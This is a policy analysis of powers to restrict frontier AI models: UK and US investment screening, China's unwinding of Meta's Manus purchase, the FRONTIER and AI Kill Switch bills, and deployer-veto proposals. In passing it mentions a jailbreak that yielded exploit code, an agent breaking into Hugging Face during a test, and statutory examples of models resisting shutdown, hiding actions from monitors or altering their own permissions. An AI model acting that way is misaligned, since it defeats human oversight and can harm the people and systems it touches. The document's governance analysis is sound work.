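Hosted access is the hardest of the three to classify. If a London hospital pays to send prompts to a model, it acquires a contractual right that lets it use the model, so on a literal reading of the Act the purchase could be a trigger event. The better argument is probably that the hospital has bought a service and has no right in relation to the weights, which it never receives and cannot alter. Otherwise, almost every business subscription to online software would give the customer "control" of the software. The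 argument is weaker if the hospital can also fine-tune the model, because "use" under the Act includes alteration.

Which reading is right may not matter much, because no one has to notify the government of such a purchase, and a review process built for about a thousand deals a year could not examine every business account. The arrangement between a developer and a host deserves more attention. A cloud company that receives a running copy of a model has a right to use it and can supply thousands of customers, so reviewing that arrangement could accomplish more than reviewing thousands of customers.

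### The American committee

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews purchases that would give foreigners control of an American business. It can also review some smaller foreign stakes in companies that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The committee normally has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. Courts cannot review the president's decision itself. But in a 2014 case brought by the Chinese-owned company Ralls, a federal appeals court held that the parties must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

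CFIUS reviews only foreign buyers, so unlike the British minister it cannot review a purchase such as SpaceX's takeover of Cursor, after which OpenAI gave notice under its contract. It also generally leaves ordinary technology licences to export control, so in the United States the Commerce Department would have been the natural authority for a case like Manchester's. CFIUS could not have acted on foreign use of Fable 5 either, because the users were Anthropic's customers, not its investors.

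### China and Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for users. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until it rebranded as a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. In December Meta announced it was buying the company for $2 billion.

Chinese authorities still considered Manus within their jurisdiction after its move to Singapore. They had been reviewing Meta's acquisition of the company since January 2026, and in March they barred two of its co-founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The investigation concerned export controls and technology transfer law, as Small (2026) reports in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform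 Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the investment and told the parties to cancel it.

By then Meta owned the company and had built its technology into some of its own products. A person familiar with the agency's thinking told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to unwind, and that the order was more of a warning to others and a source of leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump. But on 11 August Manus announced that it was returning to independence. It would delete data that "certain users" had created since 29 December and gave them until 23 August to copy it, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Other users kept their service. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, called it a rare unwinding of a prominent cross-border technology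 deal.

China reversed the acquisition, but how much of the technology it got back is less clear. Meta can return the shares and delete the code, but its engineers keep whatever they learned in the months they had access. Blocking the deal beforehand would have prevented them from learning it and spared the users whose data Manus deleted. The pressure on the founders also makes the case an awkward model for other countries. China's power over a Singapore company owned by an American one may have come more from having two of the Singapore company's founders inside China than from company law.

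### What screening adds to an export-control letter

The government can issue an "is informed" letter, like the one that took Fable 5 offline, without holding a hearing or meeting a deadline. The British minister must publish a statement of how he expects to use his call-in power, and either House of Parliament can reject the statement. He must also hear the parties, give reasons, decide within a set period unless the buyer agrees to more time, and keep the order under review. With the Treasury's consent, he can give a company financial help after a final order. If Lutnick had worked under comparable rules, Anthropic would at least have had a formal opportunity to answer the Amazon evidence.

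These protections are limited. The same minister investigates and decides, and the Manchester notice gave outsiders little more to check than Lutnick's letter did. The most useful difference is probably that British orders apply to a particular deal, so a minister worried about one buyer does not have to interrupt everyone else's access.

This process takes time. In 2025–26, A&O Shearman reports, the government took a median of 13 working days to accept a voluntary notification and 97 working days from call-in to a final order. If the minister also used the full 30 days of initial review, a deal with these typical times would take

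13 + 30 + 97 = 140 working days, or 28 weeks.

Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in less time than that. The delay is tolerable for the sale of a company, which usually takes months, and an interim order can block the transfer of weights while the minister decides. A process this slow would be useless against a customer who has found a jailbreak and needs only an afternoon to use it.

The larger gap is that a company can obtain technology without making a deal that these powers cover. A rival that hires a developer's researchers buys no shares and may need no licence, and a company that distils a model through an ordinary account may never acquire any right that a minister would think to review. In October 2026 the British government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it powers over AI companies anywhere in the world. According to *Britain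 is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect these companies and test their platforms. Such a power would apply to hosted models whether or not anyone had bought or licensed the technology.

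## Two US bills for emergency restrictions on frontier models

Two bills in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would also let officials restrict a hosted model without waiting for anyone to buy or license it. Members of both parties introduced them on 23 July, three weeks after Fable 5 returned to the market and two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the means to shut their models down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident.

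Neither bill is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and that her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who wrote it with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office on 3 January. After that date, the sponsors of both bills would have to reintroduce them.

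Democrats will control both chambers in January, which probably improves the bills' chances. But they hold about 259 House seats, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes there if every member voted.

### What the bills would allow

The table compares the emergency powers. The copy of the Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the version he introduced ten days later may differ in places.

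| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Companies that operate a covered model, offer it to others as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Models | More than 10^26 training operations | Training compute worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
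| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Finding | Developing, deploying or internally using the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred outside testing |
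| Measures | Suspending or restricting all or part of the development, deployment or internal use | Action proportionate to the incident, from suspending one account to a full shutdown |
| Duration | Provisional order: up to 45 days. Final order: 90 days, renewable on a new finding | No limit |
| Hearing and burden of proof | Developer can request a hearing within 10 days; the Secretary must decide within 30 days and show "adequate evidence" | Company can petition within 48 hours; the Secretary has five days, and silence counts as refusal; no stated burden of proof |
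| Court review | Federal trial court in Washington, only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |
| Reports to Congress | Within three days of each order, plus a report every six months | After each order, with no deadline |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million per violation per day; for wilful violations, up to $1 million and 10 years in prison | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order, and $2 million a day for other violations |

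The bills measure a model's size in different units. Suppose a rented chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. Then $100 million buys 40 million hours, in which the chips perform

40,000,000 × 3,600 × 4×10^14 ≈ 5.8×10^25 operations.

At that price, the Kill Switch Act would cover somewhat smaller models than the FRONTIER Act. If chip prices halved, $100 million would buy about 1.2×10^26 operations, and the FRONTIER Act would have the lower threshold. Fable 5 presumably exceeds both thresholds.

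Homeland Security would have to update its definitions every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. That could become a problem if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

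The model must also do one of the following in that incident: give someone help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. It also excludes information available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model.

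The single-incident requirement excludes some very costly misuse. If criminals used a model to break into 100 hospitals, one after another, at a cost of $20 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but each break-in would be far below the threshold. The campaign would meet the threshold only if Commerce treated it as one incident, and the bill does not specify when Commerce may do so.

The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present even if the harm is years away. A model that might help a terrorist group build a biological weapon over the next three years arguably presents a catastrophic risk now. A court might still insist on the ordinary meaning, that the harm itself must be imminent, but the Secretary would have a reasonable argument for acting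 on almost any catastrophic risk.

### How quickly an order could be challenged

If Commerce had issued a provisional order against Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, Lutnick would have needed only a preliminary determination that the risk existed. He would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless he explained in writing why the danger left no time to do so.

Congress would have received a copy of the order and the preliminary reasons for it by 15 June. Anthropic could have requested a hearing until 22 June, and Lutnick would have had to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would have lapsed by 27 July at the latest. If Lutnick had issued a final order on 26 July, it would have run until 24 October, and he would have needed a new finding to renew it.

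No court could have considered an ordinary challenge until the final order, so an order that lasted 18 days, as the real one did, would have ended before a court could hear such a challenge. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. However, he cannot issue another on the same facts, which prevents him from extending a restriction through consecutive 45-day orders.

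The hearing would still improve on the letter Anthropic received. The Secretary would have to share all the information he relied on, whereas in June Anthropic complained that it had only verbal evidence. Each order must also describe the danger with reasonable particularity, state what would end the order, and describe any corrective action that would help. But the Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, and "adequate evidence" is undefined.

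The Kill Switch Act allows a company to go to court sooner, but orders under it have no expiry date. The bill also does not require Homeland Security to lift an order when the danger has passed. A company that missed the 60-day deadline would apparently have to rely on the department to lift the order voluntarily.

### The shutdown capability

The Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. CISA would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue the rules. Companies would also have to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

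CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its functions, or moving the work that depends on it to an older version or a backup system. O'Brien and colleagues proposed similar measures, which they called "deployment corrections", and the bill uses the same term in its heading. Switching to last year's version would disrupt a hospital much less than a sudden shutdown would.

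Most companies that host their own models can probably do much of this already. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours. It could not cut off only foreigners, and the bill would not require that ability. The ability to suspend a pattern of use would have been more relevant, because it could have limited the shutdown to hacking requests.

The bill does not expressly require companies to test the switch before an emergency. CISA would have to audit compliance after each emergency order, but that could be too late to discover that a data centre had been left out.

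### Would the Fable 5 jailbreak have triggered either bill?

Lieu presents his bill as an answer to the Fable case. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) complains that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law", and claims that the bill deals with deployed models that have insufficient guardrails. But Homeland Security could issue an order only after a covered incident, which means one of the following:

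- the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

The Kill Switch Act would almost certainly not have allowed an order over the Fable jailbreak. The jailbreak yielded a few software flaws and one piece of exploit code. Nobody has reported any resulting deaths or damage, or any sign that Fable resisted a shutdown or hid what it was doing. A jailbroken model is doing what its user asked, so it would be odd to call this a loss of control, though officials could argue that it was one because Anthropic did not intend Fable to help with hacking. The Act also requires the incident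 to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Amazon researchers found the jailbreak while probing the model's safeguards.

At an event on 8 October, Lieu said that people must be able to turn off a model if it goes rogue "or if it's got capabilities you did not expect", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. His bill would make companies able to do this, but it would not let the government order a shutdown because of unexpected capabilities alone.

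The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering Fable because it does not require an incident. Its list includes help with a cyber weapon, and David Sacks described the jailbreak in almost those words. But the Act counts only help that is not publicly available, and in Anthropic's tests other publicly sold models could write the same exploit.

Lutnick could reply that the exclusion for public information does not count what foundation models can produce, so Congress evidently did not want one model's abilities to excuse another's. Anthropic could answer that the help itself still has to be unavailable to the public. The bill does not settle which reading is right. Anthropic also said the weaknesses were already known. If someone had published them, the exclusion would probably apply to descriptions of them, though perhaps not to the code.

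The size of the harm is a bigger obstacle. Lutnick would have had to find a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and a few minor flaws fall far short of that. He would have needed evidence that the jailbreak could unlock Mythos 5's more serious hacking abilities, and Anthropic denies that it could. A final order based on the public evidence should therefore have failed in court. Officials may have had more evidence, since Kessler told Congress that they had done their own evaluation.

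A provisional order might well have stayed in force for 18 days, since no court could have stopped it on these grounds. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have received better reasons, but the shutdown might still have happened.

Broadband Breakfast asks whether the Kill Switch Act would apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The attack arguably happened outside the test, because it reached another company's systems. But the bill covers operators that make the technology available to others, so an unreleased model may be exempt. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, although Commerce would still have to find a risk of catastrophic harm.

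### The claim to be the only federal route

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would cover any action taken "in whole or in substantial part" on that ground. An action that did not follow the bill's procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

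This clause probably would not have stopped the June order. Lutnick's legal ground was the risk that someone would divert the models to foreign military intelligence. Anthropic would have had to persuade a court that the real ground was a catastrophic risk. Sacks's remark about a cyber weapon would have supported that argument, but the government could have answered that it feared espionage, or an attack too small to count as a catastrophe.

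The clause therefore gives officials a reason to understate the danger. Officials who believe a model could kill thousands have to follow the bill's procedure, but they could avoid it by claiming to fear something less serious and using export law, without a hearing or deadline. The clause also would not affect the Department of War's ban on Claude, which is based on a different concern.

Informal pressure is even harder to prevent. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include the government's request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6. But nobody had to enforce that request, so declaring it unenforceable would have changed little. A developer could challenge such a request in court, but would be unlikely to do so if it had complied for fear of retaliation.

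The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. The FRONTIER Act forbids reading any other law as authorising restrictions because of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, and the Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security might then be able to act on a minor loss of control but not on one that threatened thousands of lives, which would need an order from Commerce.

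### Refusing one recipient

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department deny a single recipient access to a model. An order may cover "particular persons or categories of persons", particular uses, or particular ways of getting access. The Secretary could forbid Anthropic to supply one company, or let that company use a hosted model but not receive the weights. He would have to find that the deployment presented a catastrophic risk, and that finding would be very hard to make for a hospital using a model to draft discharge letters.

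Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could also order a company to suspend a single account, but only after a covered incident. The bill requires companies to be able to suspend accounts that the department identifies as risky. It does not separately authorise the department to order suspensions before such an incident.

Both powers are harder to apply when another company hosts the model. If a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, AWS, not Anthropic, has to block the account. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. That probably includes AWS while it supplies Claude on Anthropic's behalf, but it is less clear whether it includes a host that keeps a copy against the developer's wishes. Commerce could order such a host directly if the host had trained a frontier model of its own, because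 the bill does not require the restricted model to be the host's. The Kill Switch Act is simpler here because it applies to companies that operate a model, whoever trained it.

A developer could not escape an existing order by selling the model, because the order would also bind the buyer. Commerce would also learn of many sales, because large developers must renew their registration by the day they transfer ownership of a frontier model. But if the sale came before any order and the buyer had never trained a frontier model, the buyer would not be a frontier developer. California's SB 53 has a similar gap.

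### Once the weights are public

Under the FRONTIER Act, deployment includes letting third parties copy or modify a model. The Commerce Department could therefore stop a developer from publishing a model's weights if the department first made the necessary finding. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could do so only if the model had already caused an incident.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a FRONTIER Act order could require it to take down its files, stop hosting the model and stop releasing new versions. By default, the order would also cover modified versions and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, including distilled models. But it would not bind people unconnected to the developer, so they could keep using weights they had downloaded.

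The Kill Switch Act could still be useful against the largest companies that host an open model, because they run copies that they can switch off. It would not reach a hospital that runs the model on its own machines. The bill also requires covered companies to be able to shut a model down, which is impossible for copies they do not control. CISA would have to take account of how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, and could perhaps limit the requirement to a company's own servers. Without that limit, no covered company could lawfully publish its model's weights.

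### Amodei's blocking power and the Center's safeguards

Even before the June order, Dario Amodei had accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and Anthropic wanted a transparent statutory process for this, grounded in technical facts. Anthropic thereby conceded that a company should not always have the final decision about its own model. This makes its complaint about the order more credible, because the company was objecting to how the government had used a power that Anthropic already agreed it should have.

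The FRONTIER Act meets much of this proposal. It would put the power in a statute, specify the finding needed to use it, and require Commerce to publish final orders, except for sensitive material. It is weakest on technical facts. The Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment only if he has already published methods for making one. Nothing obliges him to publish any, so he could avoid the requirement by not doing so. He can also issue a provisional order without an assessment.

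The Kill Switch Act lets the government act only after an incident. It does not provide the power Amodei proposed, because blocking an unsafe deployment requires acting before the model does harm.

The Center for American Progress agrees that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models. It asks Congress to require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts, and possibly keep a power to override the president's decision. It wants these safeguards to cover open-weight models too, and to apply whatever legal authority the government uses. Such safeguards would have covered the June letter, which relied on export law. The Center calls the two bills "early attempts" to deal with some of these issues.

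Each bill only partly meets the Center's demands. The FRONTIER Act gives Congress prompt copies of orders, but it bars most early court challenges and does not require Commerce to publish provisional orders. The Kill Switch Act allows court challenges earlier and requires the company to notify its users of an order as far as practicable, so a hospital would learn why its letter-drafting tool had stopped. However, the Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for the report to Congress.

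Neither bill lets Congress override an order, and such a power would be hard to design. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision just by voting to do so. It must pass a measure and send it to the president, who would probably veto one that cancelled his own administration's order. Congress could avoid this problem by making every order expire after, say, 90 days unless it passed a law to extend it. The FRONTIER Act has a 90-day limit but lets the Secretary renew orders indefinitely without Congress's approval.

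### Too late, or too easy to abuse

Some supporters think the bills do too little. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI backs the Kill Switch Act, but says more work is needed on the risk that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, calls it "not perfect" and only a first step. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) supports the Kill Switch Act, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) calls for changes to the other bill.

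The criticism that the bills act too late applies most strongly to the Kill Switch Act. If a model causes harm but does not resist shutdown, hide its actions or pursue its own goals, the government must wait until the harm reaches 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The company then has 15 days to report the incident, although an AI agent can do a great deal of damage in an hour. The FRONTIER Act gives developers only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

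The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to hire independent assessors, who must alert Commerce within 72 hours if they conclude a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This could be a valuable warning from someone other than the developer or the government. But Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors, and developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire one. The emergency power has no such delay, so it might operate without assessors for the first year or more.

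Critics also say the FRONTIER Act would weaken state protections. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the bill targets. States could no longer impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. Her November outline would displace only weaker state laws, and Lau and colleagues say it would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

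People who fear abuse can point out that the same Secretary would issue the order, decide the hearing and renew the restriction. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model but lets a competitor release its own because his family has invested in it. That example concerns the present informal system, but the FRONTIER Act would not rule it out, because an order can name a single developer. Having to invent a written reason would be a useful deterrent for the Secretary, but a company might give in before anyone tested that reason. Anthropic made several promises about future models during an outage of 18 days, and a provisional order could last more than twice as long.

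The Kill Switch Act is also open to abuse because a covered incident doesn't have to harm anyone. Suppose an agent in our hospital changes its own permission settings to fetch a patient's blood test for a discharge letter. This harms no one, but the agent has altered a safety restriction without authorisation, which is one of the bill's examples of a loss of control. The order would have to be proportionate, so Homeland Security could hardly justify shutting the model down everywhere, but it could still open negotiations with the developer by threatening to try.

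Republican leaders have objected mainly to legislating quickly and to slowing the industry down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, and Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, opposes a moratorium because he expects China to carry on, but supports requiring a kill switch.

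Trump's remark also exposes a weakness that tighter procedure cannot fix. Under both bills the Secretary "may" issue an order, but nobody can make him do it. An independent assessor can report a danger, but an administration that considers such warnings a hoax can ignore them. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would reverse the default by requiring federal approval before anyone could deploy an advanced system, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. If officials did nothing, a model would stay off the market. This would protect the public from a careless administration, but give a hostile one an even easier way to block a company it dislikes.

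## Proposals to give the deployer the last word

Both bills would leave the decision with a federal official, and the other vetoes described so far mostly belong to developers, hosts and governments. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model, has had the least say. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to suspend some systems they think dangerous, but probably not one that only drafts discharge letters. Some writers want deployers to be able to refuse any model, or any action a model is about to take, even if the developer has approved it.

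### Capabilities for the developer, actions for the deployer

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, separates two decisions that he thinks public debate treats as one. He would have the developer decide whether to release a model or give it access to dangerous tools, because the developer sees new capabilities and signs of catastrophic risk earliest. He would have the deployer decide whether a particular action should go ahead in a particular organisation, because the deployer knows the circumstances and has to answer for the result.

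Suppose the hospital's AI agent is about to email a discharge letter to an insurer. The developer can train the model to be careful with medical records but can't know whether this patient consented or whether the address belongs to the insurer. Wang's own examples include an agent that changes live software and one that gives a contractor extra access rights during an emergency. Such commands may look routine to the developer because the risk depends on facts that only the deployer has.

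Under what he calls "deployer sovereignty", the hospital still could not unlock something the developer has blocked. The model can act only if the developer allows that kind of action and the hospital allows it at the time. The deployer has the last word only in that its refusal is enough to stop the action.

When a question involves both a catastrophic risk and local consequences, Wang wants both parties to have control. He doesn't explain who decides which kind of question a dispute is about, and that was much of the problem when Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed about surveillance.

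### How Wang scores the two sides

He compares the two models of authority on six criteria:

| Criterion | What it asks | Developer decides | Deployer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does the party that decides also bear the consequences? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can it distinguish actions that look alike but differ in their setting? | Moderate | Strong |
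| Runtime portability | Does the arrangement work across software from several suppliers? | Weak | Strong |
| Evidentiary closure | Does it leave a record of what happened and who approved it? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can it detect dangerous capabilities early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid giving a few developers still more power? | Weak | Strong |

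The ratings are Wang's own judgement, and he gives the criteria no weights. Early sight of a dangerous capability could matter more than the other five criteria together if the danger is a pandemic, so the five-to-one score may not be decisive. Wang accepts this for decisions about release. His rating of "moderate" for deployers on that criterion still seems generous, since hardly any hospital could test a model's skill with pathogens.

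Wang's argument about consequences is stronger. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock limit most damages to a year's fees, so the hospital would bear most of the cost of an expensive error. But a patient who takes the wrong dose suffers more than the hospital or Anthropic, and Wang's scheme gives patients no part in the decision.

Wang also reads official frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that they all divide responsibility between developers and the organisations that use AI. This is good evidence against leaving everything to developers, but weaker evidence for giving deployers a veto, because a duty to monitor a system does not by itself give them the power to refuse it. He cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. A veto could give them that control, but so could better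 contracts or buying less AI.

Wang, of the Toronto company Ond Holdings, concludes that organisations need something like a design he had published shortly before. He acknowledges that his closeness to the design may bias him towards it.

### A record that travels with each action

Wang describes that design in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026). An agent's action can be a typed command in one product and a request to a web service in another, which makes the logs hard to compare. Wang attaches the same kind of record, an "action certificate", to actions in every product.

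Before the agent can email the insurer, the software checks whether the hospital's rules allow the action, forbid it or require a person's approval. It then opens a certificate and notes what the agent is relying on, for example that the patient has consented. If the rules require approval, it waits for an answer where it can. Afterwards it records the outcome. The certificate shows who requested the action, who owns the rule, who runs the software, who has final authority and who approved. It also shows where the data went, whether the agent used a work or personal account, and whether anyone can undo the action. Blocked emails also get a certificate, so the hospital can later prove that it refused.

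The certificate also records whether the person asked to approve an action could have stopped it, which is probably its most useful feature. Some software waits for an answer before acting, but other software reports an email only after sending it, when refusing approval has no effect.

Wang tested the design by replaying 24 scenarios in four types of software, for a total of 96 cases. His system chose the intended response in every case, compared with 58% for a set of fixed rules. Without the information about destinations and accounts, its score fell to 87.5%. But he built the system and has not published the scenarios, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software applies his categories consistently. Only about half of the expected records of intermediate checks arrived, because the test deliberately included software that can report only afterwards. A hospital using such software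 could not veto a decision, although it would still have a certificate.

### When the deployer does not answer

Wang assumes that an organisation with the authority to decide will do so, but *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a university that had the authority and gave no decision.

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, studied programmes that give academics free or discounted access to frontier models, or computing power for AI. On 19 September 2026 she saved the public terms of 15 programmes. She excluded those whose deadlines had passed or whose pages did not mention AI, and kept ten. Developers ran six of these, universities or a consortium ran three, and a public agency ran one. Each programme was then coded twice, both times with help from AI models, on ten points such as who could apply and who was liable. Each round of coding was done without access to the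 other's results.

She had expected many hidden conditions that only a university could meet, but each pass found just three across all ten programmes. Nine programmes stated who could apply. The gaps concerned what happens after the award:

- Six did not state how long access would last.
- Seven reported no measure of whether researchers used the access or what they achieved with it.
- Five or seven, depending on the pass, did not assign liability.
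- Eight or nine did not clearly show that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by the university.

The last finding is the least certain. It includes unclear terms as well as real obstacles, and the two passes classified only five of the ten programmes the same way. Both passes also relied on AI models, so they may share mistakes that two people would not.

Lavinda then traced what happened to her own award, a workspace for 25 people at an unnamed US university. The university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring even a free AI tool. She asked whether her group, including supervised students, could use the workspace with public or unrestricted scientific information, and what approval that would require. She received an automatic ticket, but still had no substantive answer 18 days later or by the time she published.

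This case shows how access can stall without anyone refusing it. The developer could count the workspace as awarded and the university could count the request as received, while the researchers had neither permission nor a refusal they could appeal. It is one case, reported by a participant, and 18 days is not a long wait at many universities. Lavinda recommends that institutions publish who decides, what evidence they need, how soon to expect an answer and how to appeal. She also wants the programmes to report how many awards lead to use and how long that takes.

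### Four conditions for a real power to refuse

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to state publicly who can stop it. They accept an answer only if it contains four things:

- a named person with the authority to decide, instead of a committee or a job title;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will;
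- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions people challenged;
- a stop that somebody has used, or has tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

They do not treat a high number of stops as a good score, since it may result from either careful supervision or poor work earlier on. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after an objection, before anyone had to stop anything.

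They support their proposals with fifty older institutions, from football referees to bank supervisors, but describe these as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. They also expect organisations with good records to adopt AI faster, because such organisations can defend what they did. This is plausible, but they offer no data. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The conditions are still useful because an outsider can easily check them. In Lavinda's case, the published policy did not identify who would decide, so it would have failed the first condition.

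### A hospital considers a replacement model

Suppose a hospital has used the same hosted model to draft its discharge letters for a year. The model's developer has now tested and approved a replacement, and offers it to the hospital.

The hospital first needs someone who can refuse the model. Say it chooses Dr Shah, a senior doctor who oversees clinical records, and a deputy for when she is away. It puts the arrangement in writing, effective 1 March, before any offer arrives. Only Dr Shah can refuse the model, though any doctor can still refuse to sign a particular letter. Rosenbacke and colleagues want objections to come from people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through, so the manager who would save money by upgrading is a poor choice.

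Real hospitals may prefer a committee. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes one at UW Health, an American health system, that checks predictive models on UW Health's own data and has clinicians review them. Dr Shah's hospital could let a committee weigh the evidence, as long as she is responsible for the decision.

She will learn little about discharge letters from the developer's general test scores. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that deployers write down what a model must do, group their tests by type of risk, and block an update if any group's score falls below its limit. The hospital could test medicines, follow-up appointments and layout separately, so that a neater layout cannot make up for wrong doses. In their small trial with 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models, database and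 login code stayed stable, but some newer models failed formatting tasks.

An average can also hide new mistakes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge how relevant documents are to a search. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. If the same happened with the hospital's letters, and the old model got 900 out of 1,000 right, the replacement would get about 60 of those 900 wrong. It could still reach a total of 920 by correcting 80 of the old model's 100 mistakes. Dr Shah would want to see the 60 letters with new mistakes before agreeing to the replacement.

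She also has to allow for chance. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, applied different rules for accepting updates to past data from 12 clinical prediction tasks. A rule that accepted every update with a better test score was wrong a fifth of the time, meaning that the update was no better, or was worse, on new data. A stricter rule chose each update on one part of the data, judged it on another, and required a minimum gain after allowing for chance. It accepted no false improvements in those tasks. These were prediction models, not language models, but the same problem arises with letters. Suppose the old model makes serious errors in 20 of 400 test letters and the new one in 16. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

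√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

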